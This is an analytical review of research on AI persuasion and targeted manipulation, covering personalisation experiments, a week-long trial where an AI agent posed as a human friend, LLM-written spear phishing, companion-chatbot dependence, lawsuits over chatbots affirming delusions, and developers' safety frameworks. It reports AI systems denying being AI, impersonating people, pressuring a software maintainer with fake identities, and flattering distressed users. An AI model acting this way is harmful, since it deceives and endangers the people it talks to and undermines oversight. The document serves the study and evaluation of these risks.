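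Later evidence confirms that the threat is real. Burtch (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, found clear differences between the audiences in 181,890 tests that compared one advert with another on Meta's platforms, but no meaningful imbalance in 3,204 tests that compared people eligible to see an advert with a group that saw none. This is a good reason not to treat the 1.54 as a clean causal estimate, though it doesn't show how much the problem affected the 2017 campaigns.

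### Messages written for one reader

People no longer have to write a separate advert for each type of person, because language models can do it. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages tailored to people's psychological profiles. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages were significantly more influential than those that weren't personalised. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also reported an advantage for political adverts that matched a reader's personality, but measured only how persuasive people found them. Warnings may not protect people much, according to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which used British political adverts and pop-up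 notices.

Hackenburg and Margetts measured people's positions on the issues themselves, in a much larger sample of 8,587 Americans. Each person supplied ten facts about themselves, such as age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a 200-word message about one of four issues. Some messages used the reader's real attributes, some used false ones and some used none. A control group read nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved support.

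| Issue | Real attributes | False attributes | No attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

Tailored messages did no better overall than generic ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. The reported significance level implies that tailoring added at most about 1 point on average. More information didn't clearly help either, since each extra attribute added 0.13 points, which could be due to chance.

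The false attributes help test whether GPT-4 made use of what it was told about the reader. On NATO, messages tailored to the reader beat messages tailored to somebody else by almost 5 points, so GPT-4 did use the information, but it would have done better without it. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe, or reduced them to off-putting stereotypes. Perhaps the strongest argument for each position also appealed to nearly everyone.

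### A debate with an informed opponent

The strongest result in favour of personalisation comes from an experiment with live debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paired 900 Americans with either GPT-4 or another participant. The debates followed these steps:

1. Participants reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.
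2. They rated their agreement with a proposition, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, from 1 to 5.
3. Software told each person which side to argue, whatever they believed.
4. The two sides wrote an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion in about ten minutes.
5. Participants rated the proposition again.

In some debates, the opponent could see six details about the participant. The researchers estimated the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent after the debate, and compared them with the odds after debating a human who didn't have those details.

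| Opponent | Saw the participant's details | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to 23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | 21.9% | −16.2% to 77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 81.2% | 26.0% to 160.7% |

An 81.2% increase in the odds is smaller than it sounds. If 30% of people ended above a certain level of agreement after debating a human, about 44% would after debating personalised GPT-4. The paper also reports that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. That figure excludes ties and doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 64.4% of its opponents.

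Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of personalisation. The odds were about 1.5 times as high with the personal details as without them, but this difference was only just significant (P = 0.04), and each version debated just 150 people. Small studies with barely significant results tend to overestimate effects.

In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had been arguing and away from their opponent's. Part of personalised GPT-4's advantage over the baseline may therefore be that it avoided hardening people's views. The result also suggests that attempts at persuasion can put some people off.

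### Why the results conflict

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that studies disagree partly because they define and carry out personalisation differently. One obvious difference is the data, since Matz and colleagues used psychological traits and Hackenburg and Margetts used mostly demographic ones. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answer that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that real campaigns have such data but rarely have personality scores. This is a good defence of their study as a test of election campaigns, but it is less relevant to a company whose assistant has read a user's messages for years.

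The amount of personal data can't be the whole explanation, because Salvi and colleagues found a gain with only six demographic details. But their generic opponent was unusually weak because they had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which kept it from presenting many facts. A persuader with so little space may gain a lot from knowing which point to raise. In Hackenburg and Margetts' study, the generic message had 200 words to make the most widely appealing case, while a tailored message may have used some of its words on a poor guess about the reader.

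Dialogue might also make personal details more useful, because a persuader can test a guess and drop it. But dialogue also helps a persuader who lacks those details, since people explain what they think as they talk. Personal information added less than one point in the 19-model study's conversations and gave no clear advantage in the Zurich team's Reddit replies. Argyle and colleagues found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

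The largest experiments therefore suggest that giving a capable model a few demographic facts about a person adds between zero and about one percentage point to its persuasive effect. The debate result could reflect a larger gain in short, constrained exchanges, but researchers would need to repeat the experiment with more people and a stronger generic opponent.

### From a demographic group to a known person

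These small gains are weak evidence about what a model could do with deep knowledge of one person. A message written for a 50-year-old Republican nurse still targets the average member of a group, though a narrower one, and people who share those traits can respond in opposite ways. Someone who knows that a particular nurse has a gambling debt, trusts her brother and is afraid of losing her job could offer her money, impersonate her brother or threaten her job, instead of just rephrasing a policy argument. None of the personalisation experiments tested anything like that.

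Deep knowledge of a person may also fail to make a message more persuasive. Matz and colleagues called their 2017 results conservative because they had used only one Like per person, and Salvi and colleagues expected stronger effects from personality or moral values. Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring but thought better models or methods might produce one. These are reasonable predictions rather than findings. In Shen and colleagues' study, personality scores didn't reliably help models predict belief change. In the NATO experiment, tailoring a message to the wrong person removed most of the effect the generic message had. A model that draws a false conclusion from someone's private messages could make the same mistake with more confidence.

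The existing evidence should reduce concern about campaigns that feed voter records to a chatbot, but it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk from a system with detailed information about its target. To test that risk directly, researchers could give a model months of messages from consenting participants and compare its persuasiveness with that of the same model given a stranger's messages or none. If ratings have the same 15-point spread as before, detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 900 people per group. Even then, the test would measure only the average benefit of that information, and some participants might be far easier to persuade than others.

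## Judging sustained influence over a chosen person

A targeted attempt differs from a survey chat in more than knowledge of the target. Suppose a fraudster wants an accountant to pay a false invoice. He picks her because she can release the money, and he learns from stolen emails which suppliers she deals with. Posing as one of them, he writes to her for weeks and phones occasionally until she trusts him. Only then does he ask for the payment, which could get her fired. In a survey chat, a stranger talks with a model for ten minutes and loses nothing by agreeing with its arguments.

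No experiment described here includes every feature of the accountant's case, but several include some of them.

### A week with a false friend

The closest experiment concerns romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim towards fake investments. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 2025) told volunteers they would get to know two people over WhatsApp for a study of online relationships. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that denied being an AI. Participants spent at least 15 minutes a day with each partner for a week, and the conversations stayed platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

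Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's. They also reported more trust overall in the AI partner than in the human (p = 0.007) and sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages.

The installation result is weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to 10 people for the AI and 4 for the human. On an exact test for paired answers, that difference is statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The apps were also of different kinds, as the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app. Another ten people enrolled but withdrew, for reasons that Gressel and colleagues consider unrelated to the study. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the rates would have been 31% and 13%.

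The human partners also set a modest standard for comparison, because they took part as part of their regular work, without a scammer's months of practice or the pressure of forced labour.

A more basic gap is that nobody asked participants to install an app on the first day. Many people might install a free productivity app for a polite stranger, so the trial can't show how much the week of friendship contributed. It does show that an AI can keep up a false identity for a week with people who have agreed to talk to it. Nearly all the participants who had doubts decided that their partner was human.

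Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None of the interviewees described an AI that handled the whole trust-building stage, and senior staff made the final request for money. A test of a human working with AI would therefore resemble current fraud more closely than a test of an AI working alone.

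In other scam tests, such as *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) and *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), language models play both the scammer and the victim. These tests can show whether a model will attempt a fraud. But simulated targets have proved a poor guide to how people change their minds, and *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* acknowledges that they can't fully capture how unpredictable people are.

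### Who clicks on a personal email

Researchers have done much larger experiments on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to try to get someone to click a link or reveal private details. Spear phishing targets a particular person with a message written for them.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 101 people, mostly from universities, to receive one of four kinds of email. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 7,741 people at a university. The table shows the share of recipients who clicked.

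| Kind of email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% | Not tested |
| Personalised by humans | 54% | 24.2% |

The 2024 trial is the source of the claim that AI phishing matches human experts. AI and experts tied, but each group had only about 25 people, so their true click rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. Participants had also signed up for a study and expected targeted marketing emails from it, which probably made them more willing to click. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the published version of the trial, gives the same click rates.

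The newer experiment is far larger, and in it the AI's emails did much worse than those that humans had personalised. This may be because Czybik and colleagues used only open models that they could run on their own machines, whereas Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The recipients had also received security training and knew they were in a study, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work. Personalisation multiplied clicks by 2.4 according to the institute, by 2.74 according to the paper, and by about 2.6 according to the rounded rates in the table. All three figures are large relative increases, at a cost of about three cents per email.

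A phishing email has to look as if it comes from someone with a reason to write, and a correct detail about the recipient's work helps with that. An argument about NATO doesn't have to look that way, so the phishing result need not conflict with the finding that personal details add little to political persuasion.

But more detail about a person doesn't always help. Czybik and colleagues found the highest click rates among people with a low or medium amount of public information about them. In the 2024 trial, the human experts sent everyone in their group the same email, and it drew as many clicks as AI emails based on a detailed profile of each person.

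In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write phishing emails to 180 American workers at four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace alone up to a named coworker and a shared project. Participants knew that the emails were simulated. With each extra level, the odds that a participant said they would click rose by 28%. If 20% said they would click at the lowest level, for example, about 34% would say so at the highest. Details that fitted a person's actual routine made an email more believable, while vague or mistaken ones made it seem fake.

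### From a click to a loss

Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes a test in which about 11% of 108 older American volunteers clicked on scam emails that chatbots had written. Nobody asked the volunteers for money, so the test can't show how many would have paid. It also had no comparison group.

Three other studies come closer to an action with a cost:

- In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), researchers sent simulated phishing emails to about 9,000 university employees and recorded who went on to enter data as well as who clicked.
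- In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots and examined what each person disclosed about themselves. A disclosure of this kind is a real cost, though usually a small one.
- In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), an AI phoned participants who were playing the part of company staff and tried to get sensitive information from them. The information was fictitious, so they had nothing of their own to protect.

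### What weeks of chatting do

Trials of companion chatbots cover longer periods than the scam trials, but they measure attachment to the chatbot, not obedience to it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned people to different ways of interacting with a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. People who used it for longer each day ended the trial with more emotional dependence on it and more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels.

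The researchers didn't control how long people used the chatbot, so this part of the result is only a correlation. Heavy use may create dependence, or people who are becoming dependent may use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all changed anyone's loneliness.

People don't always grow more attached to a chatbot as they talk to it more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which 118 people had seven short conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that predates current language models. Over time, they liked it less and told it less about themselves. It is doubtful whether that holds for today's far more fluent systems.

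Chatbots may also help lonely people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that over seven days, loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it. Loneliness also declined from day to day, but it did in the control group too, so the chatbot probably didn't cause that slower decline.

No one tried to exploit participants' attachment in any of these trials. A month-long trial that ended with a request, as the romance-baiting trial did, would test whether dependence makes people easier to influence.

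### What the missing features do to a result

The table lists the seven features of the accountant's case, the studies closest to each, and the probable error in a test that leaves the feature out. The last column is a judgement, because nobody has measured most of these errors.

| Feature | Closest test | Probable error if a test omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Target chosen in advance | None chose people for what they control | Too high for guarded officials, too low for vulnerable people |
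| Private information | Public profiles (Czybik and colleagues); workplace details (Francia and colleagues) | Too low, at least for impersonation |
| Weeks of contact | One week (Gressel and colleagues); four weeks without persuasion (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*) | Too low, unless the target becomes suspicious |
| Trust | Gressel and colleagues | Too low |
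| False identity | The romance-baiting trial and most phishing trials | Too low if the attacker can pose as someone the target knows |
| Several channels | Voice alone (*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*) | Too low |
| Costly action | Disclosure of personal details (*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*) | Too high |

Most of the entries suggest that the tests underestimate influence, but a simple count would be misleading because what a person stands to lose by acting could outweigh the rest. People will do a lot for a friendly stranger when they have nothing to lose, and an accountant has strong reasons to check an invoice that don't apply to a puzzle app. A survey result could therefore be far too high for the accountant, even if it is too low for users of companion chatbots.

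A false identity probably matters more when the target already trusts the person being impersonated, as the accountant trusts her supplier, than when that person is a stranger, like the unknown teacher the chatbot posed as.

### People who changed drastically

Lawsuits and clinical papers describe people who deteriorated badly over weeks or months of heavy chatbot use. The lawsuits give one side's account.

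In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself. Legal Newsline's *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* describes two suits against OpenAI, one for his estate and one for his mother's. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him and convinced him that she wanted to kill him. It also says that his mental health had declined since a 2018 divorce and that he had struggled with alcohol. According to Storyboard18's *US lawsuit links ChatGPT to fatal shooting, sparks debate on AI accountability*, his mother's estate says that he spent hours a day with ChatGPT in the months before the killing, but the full conversations are not public. OpenAI says it designed ChatGPT to calm people in distress and direct them to real-world support.

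Others make similar claims. The family of Christian Madison, who died by suicide at 29, says that ChatGPT made her emotionally dependent and reinforced delusions that it was her God. OpenAI disputes this, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die*. In a suit reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his existing delusions.

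In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three more suits against OpenAI. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. His parents say he had no history of mental illness, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If they are right, his case doesn't fit the explanation that chatbots affect only people who are already ill.

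Clinicians have no stake in a lawsuit, but their reports show how hard it is to isolate the chatbot's part:

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Their diagnosis was that drugs or another substance had brought on the episode.
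- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur. She also had a fever, confusion and total insomnia, so doctors looked for a physical illness.
- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who improved little after six weeks of treatment for psychosis and had begun to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. He already had delusions when he was referred for treatment, so the chatbot may have prolonged his illness without having started it.

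These cases show that some people's beliefs and behaviour change far more during long chatbot use than any survey experiment has recorded. Surviving transcripts can also show a chatbot agreeing with a delusion. The cases can't show how often such changes happen, or whether the person would have stayed well without the chatbot.

Timing alone is weak evidence of cause when so many people use chatbots. Suppose 2 in every 10,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, whether or not they use a chatbot. Among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, that would be 140,000 people a year. If one in a hundred of them had been a heavy user beforehand, heavy use would precede psychosis by coincidence in 1,400 cases a year. The known cases may also leave out people whom chatbots did harm, because most families never sue and most doctors never publish case reports.

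Psychiatrists and other researchers are suitably cautious about "AI-induced psychosis". Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, treat it as a working idea, not an established diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's tendency to flatter and to invent facts. That is plausible, but testing it would require measuring how much each person used the chatbot. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* notes that nobody had measured this systematically for at least one of the sources it compiles.

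These cases also differ from the accountant's because nobody is said to have instructed the chatbots to influence anyone, and the users sought them out. They are therefore a reason to worry about companion chatbots and distressed users, but they provide little evidence about whether an attacker could use AI to control a healthy official who isn't looking for a friend.

### An ethical test

Researchers have protected participants in ways that made their experiments less realistic or more limited. Francia and colleagues told people that the emails were fake, because an undisclosed test would have sent highly personal, deceptive emails to real workplaces. The phone-call experiment used role-play. Czybik and colleagues made their experiment part of a university's security training, which kept it realistic but limited it to a single email.

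A better test would ask people to agree in advance to be deceived. Researchers could give each participant £50 and a secret code, and explain that anyone who obtains the code can take the money. They would warn participants that somebody might try to get it at some point in the next two months, without saying when or how, or whether an AI would be involved. They would then randomly assign participants to one of three groups:

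- an AI befriends them for a month before it asks for the code;
- an AI asks for the code on the first day;
- a trained human befriends them for a month before asking.

Comparing the two AI groups would isolate the effect of sustained contact, which the romance-baiting trial couldn't do. If 10% of people gave up the code on the first day and 20% after a month, the researchers would need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could also split the month-long AI group so that the AI could read some participants' own messages, with their permission.

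Gressel and colleagues have shown how to supervise such a trial. They screened volunteers for severe distress, used software to search the chats for warning signs, and had a person review the chats twice a day. They set rules for pausing or ending a conversation, and told participants the truth as soon as the study ended. They report that nobody was harmed. The code experiment would need the same protections, and the researchers should return any lost money. The AI should not impersonate a participant's real friends or colleagues, who haven't agreed to take part.

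The warning would make participants more wary, and the screening would exclude some of the people most at risk. A high success rate would therefore be strong evidence of danger, but a low one would be only weak evidence that people who are lonely, ill or unsuspecting are safe. The trial would also measure only an average across participants, as any trial does.

No ethics board should allow a trial that tries to make people delusional. Researchers could instead randomly assign consenting users to an ordinary chatbot or to one that challenges false beliefs more firmly, and compare how the two groups fare over several months.

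### Whether anyone can claim inability

No developer can currently support a general claim that its model is unable to exert targeted influence. That would require a test that the model fails, and models mostly succeed in the closest existing tests. In one, an AI won at least as much trust over a week of conversation as lightly trained humans did. In another, phishing messages written by small open models had more than twice the click rate of generic ones. The models in these trials were much weaker than current ones.

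One failed attempt also would not prove that an AI is unable to influence a chosen person. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cyber test in which an agent used fake identities to try to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

The opposite claim, that AI can reliably control a chosen person, has no better support. Nobody in these trials gave up anything of great value, and no trial targeted anyone whose job requires suspicion.

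Published evidence also gives developers little reason to rely on safeguards instead. Gressel and colleagues told three models to pose as a person, then asked each one whether it was an AI in five different ways, 20 times each. None of the replies disclosed that it was. The researchers also ran three companies' moderation tools on invented romance-baiting conversations, and none of the tools correctly identified any of them. These were 2025 models and tools, so newer ones may do better, but a developer would have to show that.

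A narrower claim is easier to defend when it rests on how the target is protected. If the accountant's company requires a second person to approve every large payment, after calling the supplier on a number already on file, persuading her alone won't release the money. This is true even if the model is extremely persuasive. The argument doesn't apply to someone who confides in a chatbot alone at night, because nobody else has to approve what that person believes.

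## Setting thresholds and deciding whether to track persuasion

A developer has to decide whether to release a model long before anyone has run the ideal trial. Large developers make this decision under safety frameworks, in which they commit to testing for certain dangerous capabilities, called tracked categories, and to adding safeguards or holding a model back when it reaches a stated threshold. OpenAI made persuasion a tracked category in 2023 and removed it in April 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

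### How a test result becomes a decision

The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework describes how OpenAI gets from a score to a decision:

1. OpenAI works out how a capability could lead to severe harm and sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do.
2. Staff choose automated tests that stand in for that capability, and decide in advance which score would suggest that a model has reached the threshold.
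3. They run the tests before release and send the results to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group.
4. The committee decides whether the model has reached the threshold, or asks for a slower investigation, such as a study by outside experts.
5. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the committee's recommendation.

The committee can consider other evidence as well as test scores. But the process depends on the second step, finding a test whose scores correspond to the description in the first. For persuasion, OpenAI never found such a test above the lower levels.

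### OpenAI's four levels

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (December 2023) defined a model's persuasive ability by the kind of human persuasion the model could make almost free.

| Level | What the model's content can do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed, or a conversation with a random person | It would be like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
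| High | Persuade about as well as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing one only if it rated High or below. The company admitted that its thresholds from Medium upwards were speculative.

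OpenAI rated o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion, meaning about as persuasive as typical human writing. Its tests could roughly support that rating, since the people who write replies on ChangeMyView are fairly typical writers. The tests could not have identified a High model, meaning one as persuasive as a person who changes a whole country. Even a score above OpenAI's "superhuman" line would only show how graders rate written replies, and such a person presumably owes much of their influence to fame, a following and years of work, which the tests don't include.

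The scale also has a wide gap between Medium and High. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers, who are far more persuasive than a random person but don't usually bring about change across a country. Under the 2023 definitions, one assessor could rate such a system Medium and another High. Whether OpenAI was allowed to release the system would have depended on which rating it accepted.

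An average effect can't establish the Critical level, because "almost anyone" includes the people who are hardest to persuade. If a model persuaded all 59 people in a random sample, researchers could be 95% confident that it would persuade at least 95% of the population. But they could not ethically ask those 59 people to do something that really harmed their interests. Current systems seem to be well short of this level, at least in short chats. In the expert study, about half of the people who opposed a policy still didn't support it afterwards, even though they had nothing to lose by agreeing.

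### The removal in April 2025

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework with a version that tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
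- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement stayed on OpenAI's list of tracked risks or were added to it. OpenAI also created a second tier of "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds, and moved nuclear and radiological risks there. It put persuasion in neither tier, writing that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" without saying which criteria they failed.

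The 2023 framework put tests of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information, in its persuasion category. The new framework still mentions successful social engineering, but as part of "long-range autonomy", a research category for models that can carry out a long attack without human direction.

For everything else, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three replacements: the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse.

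A developer could defend a decision to stop tracking persuasion by arguing that the harm is too small, that nobody can measure it well enough, or that other methods deal with it better. OpenAI's explanation contains elements of all three arguments, but each needs different evidence.

### Whether the harm is severe enough

OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths, injuries and economic damage. That leaves out much of what people fear from persuasion, because a foreign government could swing an election without killing anyone or destroying any property. In 2023, OpenAI gave the threat to elections as its reason for the High level. By 2025, it had changed which harms counted, and its explanation that year included no evidence that the threat to elections had shrunk.

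Fraud is easier to compare with the threshold. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance studies, the share of people who staked bonus money was ten percentage points higher after a chat with an explicitly steered model than after reading cards. Suppose a fraudster achieved the same increase with real savings, and each extra victim lost $1,000. The average loss would be $100 per person reached, so the fraudster would have to reach 2 billion people to cause $200 billion of damage. On this estimate, OpenAI has a reasonable case that fraud by chatbot falls below its threshold.

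The case is weaker for harm to users' mental health. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, as saying that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Harms to individual users could add up to a threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, because ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025. If long conversations caused death or grave injury to one in 100,000 of them, the total would be 7,000, though nobody knows the true rate.

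Harm that builds up in this way might still fail the last criterion, because it isn't instantaneous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), a commentary on the new version, could find no other technical explanation for why persuasion was removed. He traces the criterion to Meta and grants that it has a purpose, since society can often deal with a harm after it starts. But he objects that persuasion could prevent its own correction, because the people it influenced would not want to undo it.

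The follow-up data are evidence against this for current models, at least on policy questions. Most of AI's effect on opinions had disappeared after a few months, without anyone trying to reverse it. But the consequences of a changed opinion can last much longer, since a voter who returns to their old view in spring can't take back a vote from the previous autumn. Mowshowitz is also worried about much more persuasive future models, and he argues that a preparedness framework should track a risk long before it becomes a problem. That is a good argument for continuing to test even if today's models are far below the threshold.

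### Whether anyone can measure it

An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn found OpenAI's decision reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is released. He also called persuasion a more amorphous risk than chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

Persuasion is in one respect easier to measure than those risks, because researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to talk to a model and record the effect, whereas nobody can run a trial of a biological attack. But OpenAI's criterion requires tests to track the potential for severe harm, which is harder. The experiments give good estimates of how one conversation changes a volunteer's opinion, but are much less reliable for predicting how a campaign would affect an election.

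Difficulty of measurement could explain why persuasion lost its thresholds, but not why OpenAI removed it from the framework altogether. Under its own rules, OpenAI could have moved persuasion to the research categories, which it created partly for capabilities that need more work "before they can be rigorously measured". It put nuclear risks there even though it says nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting.

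Speed may also have mattered. OpenAI said it needed automated tests because it was releasing models more often, and of all persuasion tests, automated ones correspond least well to real changes of mind. The framework does allow slower studies, however, and without them a developer can miss differences like the gap of 3.5 percentage points between two versions of GPT-4o.

### Whether other methods handle it better

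The best argument for the removal is that a model's persuasiveness is a small part of what makes an influence campaign dangerous. Reach, repetition and control of an audience matter at least as much, and pre-release tests can't measure any of them. Investigators who watch how people use a model can see actual campaigns, such as the fake news sites and invented think tank that OpenAI and Anthropic exposed in 2026.

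Each of OpenAI's replacements has gaps. A ban on political campaigning stops only customers who obey it or get caught. OpenAI also supports C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where images and other media came from. These records may help people spot a fake photograph, but they do little to limit persuasion by a chatbot, which can be just as persuasive when people know it is artificial.

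The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* commits the company not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, but the specification's effect depends on how well the models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's specification 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 is now old, and later models may do better. OpenAI revised the specification in October 2026 and made "human agency" one of its five core values, but according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz finds that the basic commitments, which OpenAI calls red-line principles, did not change.

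More seriously, none of the replacements commits OpenAI to withholding a model, however persuasive it is. Usage rules and misuse investigations take effect after release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies stopped prioritising risks just as their systems came close to posing them. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was pursuing revenue. There is no public evidence about the motive, but OpenAI could have kept the tests and added the monitoring, since the two don't conflict.

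### Google DeepMind's opposite choice

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation. CCLs are capability thresholds at which a model may pose severe risk without safeguards. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional harm "at severe scale" (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*).

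Google DeepMind's critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation is a better starting point than OpenAI's old levels in one respect, because its definition includes harm as well as skill. A model that beat every debater in the world would not reach the CCL unless someone could plausibly use it to cause severe harm. But assessors must estimate that harm, and the public definition doesn't say how many people must be harmed or how much money lost for it to count as severe. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory.

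The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) adds a lower tier for less extreme risks. This tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as AI research and misalignment, but not manipulation. A model that made ordinary scams much more successful might therefore not reach any formal level.

If a model reaches the manipulation CCL, Google DeepMind has to write a safety case and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public. The company may consider whether other public models can already do the same. For manipulation, this allowance could excuse almost any release, because several companies' models persuade about equally well and each new one adds little to what a manipulator could already get elsewhere.

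### From odds ratios to "not reached"

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied the new level for the first time to a major release. The assessment went roughly as follows:

1. Google DeepMind's experts chose high-risk subjects in which they considered severe harm least remote.
2. Researchers measured how much more often the model changed beliefs and behaviour than a source without generative AI did. King writes that the methods of the nine manipulation studies, which express this comparison as odds ratios, are the foundation for Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro.
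3. They compared the results with those of earlier models and with an "alert threshold", which Google DeepMind sets below the CCL as an early warning.
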